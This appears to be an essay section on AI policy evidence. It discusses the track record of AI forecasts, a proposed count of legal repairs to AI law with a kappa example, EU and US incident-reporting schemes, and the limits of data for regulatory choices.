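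Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Over the same period, others were too slow. In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

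A regulator therefore can't correct an expert forecast by shifting it in one direction. Consulting experts one at a time may also not be worthwhile. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the formula. If a simple trend line would have predicted an ability, people's failure to predict it is poor evidence that scale makes AI unpredictable.

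The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. That is unusually candid, but a hit rate doesn't show whether the predictions were hard, so forecasters also have to state probabilities.

The EU may already be starting to build a better record. Companies that follow the code of practice must estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office receives these estimates unredacted, so it could score them. It would also need to ask how much compute each company expected to use, because the code requires them to forecast only dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected public predictions that people can score in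 early 2027.

Such a record would take years to build. Compute increases tenfold about every 17 months, so ten rounds of forecasts would take about 14 years. Developers will also change their methods in every round, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that training compute alone determines ability "increasingly fraught". Success on narrow questions also wouldn't prove that forecasters can handle vague ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general.

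### A count of legal repairs

Researchers could list every change to AI law since 2021 and code each one as an adjustment, an extension or a replacement. They could also record what lawmakers were responding to, such as model size, a new method or the number of users. If scale changes the kind of problem, replacements should be common, and lawmakers in different countries should keep making them in response to larger models. If it doesn't, replacements should be rare and have other causes.

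A few changes show how the coding would work:

| Change | Type of repair | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, December 2023 | Replacement, for model developers | Generality, with pressure from mass use |
| US ruling on AI voices in phone calls, February 2024 | Extension | A new method, voice cloning |
| EU delay to high-risk duties, July 2026 | Adjustment | Late technical standards |
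| EU ban on apps that create fake nudes, July 2026 | Extension | Misuse of image generators |
| Possible change to the EU's compute threshold | Adjustment | Growth in training compute |

The last row comes from a statement, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, by the people who chaired the drafting of the EU code. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the duties for systemic risk, and they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon need changing. This is the only row where size is the main cause, and it requires only a new threshold. But the five examples were chosen by hand, so they prove nothing about other cases.

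The documents needed for a proper count exist, at least for the United States. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses 883 American documents from AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws and policies, which has 78 tags for describing a document's content. The paper also describes a collection of 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025, which Tuan Pham and others assembled to study how legislators copy one another's wording. The tags and text comparisons help researchers find relevant laws, but someone would still have to read each law to decide what it repaired and why.

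Language models could speed up the reading. However, Carvão's group warns that commercial models give different answers depending on the model and the prompt, and that their assumptions are hard to see. At least two people should therefore code a large sample independently. Suppose each calls 50 of 100 changes adjustments, 40 extensions and 10 replacements, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on 42, since 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

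kappa = (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.66

That level of agreement is respectable for this kind of work, but the two coders could reach it while agreeing on only three replacements, the category that matters most here. They should report their agreement on replacements separately.

Copied bills are another problem, because twenty states passing nearly the same text is closer to one decision than to twenty. Pham's data would help to group such bills. A count of amendments also leaves out every case in which existing law was sufficient, such as the Air Canada chatbot ruling. Researchers would need to add a sample of court and agency decisions, or they would overestimate how often existing law fails to handle AI.

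Politicians' stated reasons are not fully reliable either. A legislator may talk about very large models because they are in the news, then vote for a rule that applies to models of every size. Coders should check what triggers the new duty as well as what its supporters said about it.

### Incident reports

Reports of harm could show whether existing law is failing. For each incident, a lawyer would ask whether someone had broken an existing law, and whether a victim, prosecutor or regulator could do anything about it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar exercise in their report for California. They expected agencies could deal with some newly discovered harms under powers they already have, and that reviewing those powers would reveal any gaps.

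If larger models create a new kind of problem, some incidents should fall outside the existing categories of fraud, negligence, hacking and defective products, and the rate of such incidents should rise with model size among models that people use in similar ways. If AI is more like earlier technologies, nearly all incidents should fit those categories, and they should depend more on how people use a model than on its size.

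The EU has the most detailed reporting scheme. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In the first report, the company must name the model and describe the chain of events. It must submit a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

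As of early December 2026, incident-reporting laws give the public little to study. EU officials must treat the reports as confidential. California has required incident reports since January 2026, but its law exempts them from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York's law is not yet in force. Outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, journalism, and volunteer projects such as the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly press reports.

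Even with full access to these official reports, researchers could not use them to compare large models with small ones, because all three schemes cover only models above a high threshold or the companies that build them. Reported incidents will therefore concentrate in the largest models whether or not those models are more dangerous. For a fair comparison, researchers would need reports about smaller models too, perhaps from hospitals, police forces and security companies.

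Researchers would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose a large model causes 20 incidents in 10 billion conversations, and a small one causes five in 1 billion. The large model has four times as many incidents but less than half the rate, at two per billion conversations against five. Even these rates would be misleading if people gave the larger model riskier work. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that there is still very little evidence on what people use these models for.

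Incident records are least informative about the worst dangers. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching top virologists. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one. Ten years without one would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, despite the fivefold difference in yearly risk.

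### What data cannot decide

Even perfect data would not determine where repairing a rule ends and replacing it begins. The EU's 2023 agreement created a new type of duty for a small number of model developers and kept the old approach for thousands of other companies. The same facts could support calling this a modest addition to the law, based on the number of companies affected, or a new regime, based on where the most capable systems come from.

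Carvão and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they scored AI policies. They had to decide how much each feature of a law should count, and the experts they interviewed found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise. They published their weights and code so that others could substitute different weights. Researchers who count repairs could similarly set a strict and a loose definition of "replacement" before they start, and report the results for both. If only the loose definition produced many replacements, readers would know that the disagreement was about the definition.

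The other choice is how much to do before the results arrive. The experts' estimates imply that the added risk of an epidemic, 1.2 percentage points a year, amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths annually. But nobody has a track record of forecasting such epidemics, and the same experts were wrong by years about when models would match virologists. A government could reasonably act on the figure or discount it heavily. The EU code leans towards acting, since its signatories accept that they should consider where current trends lead when the science is too incomplete for a full assessment.

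A standing panel of scientists could narrow the factual disagreement. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors seek consensus through discussion instead of voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and record dissent. If such a panel told a government that a danger was "unlikely", and defined the word, the government would still have to decide how much money, convenience or freedom to give up for protection against it.
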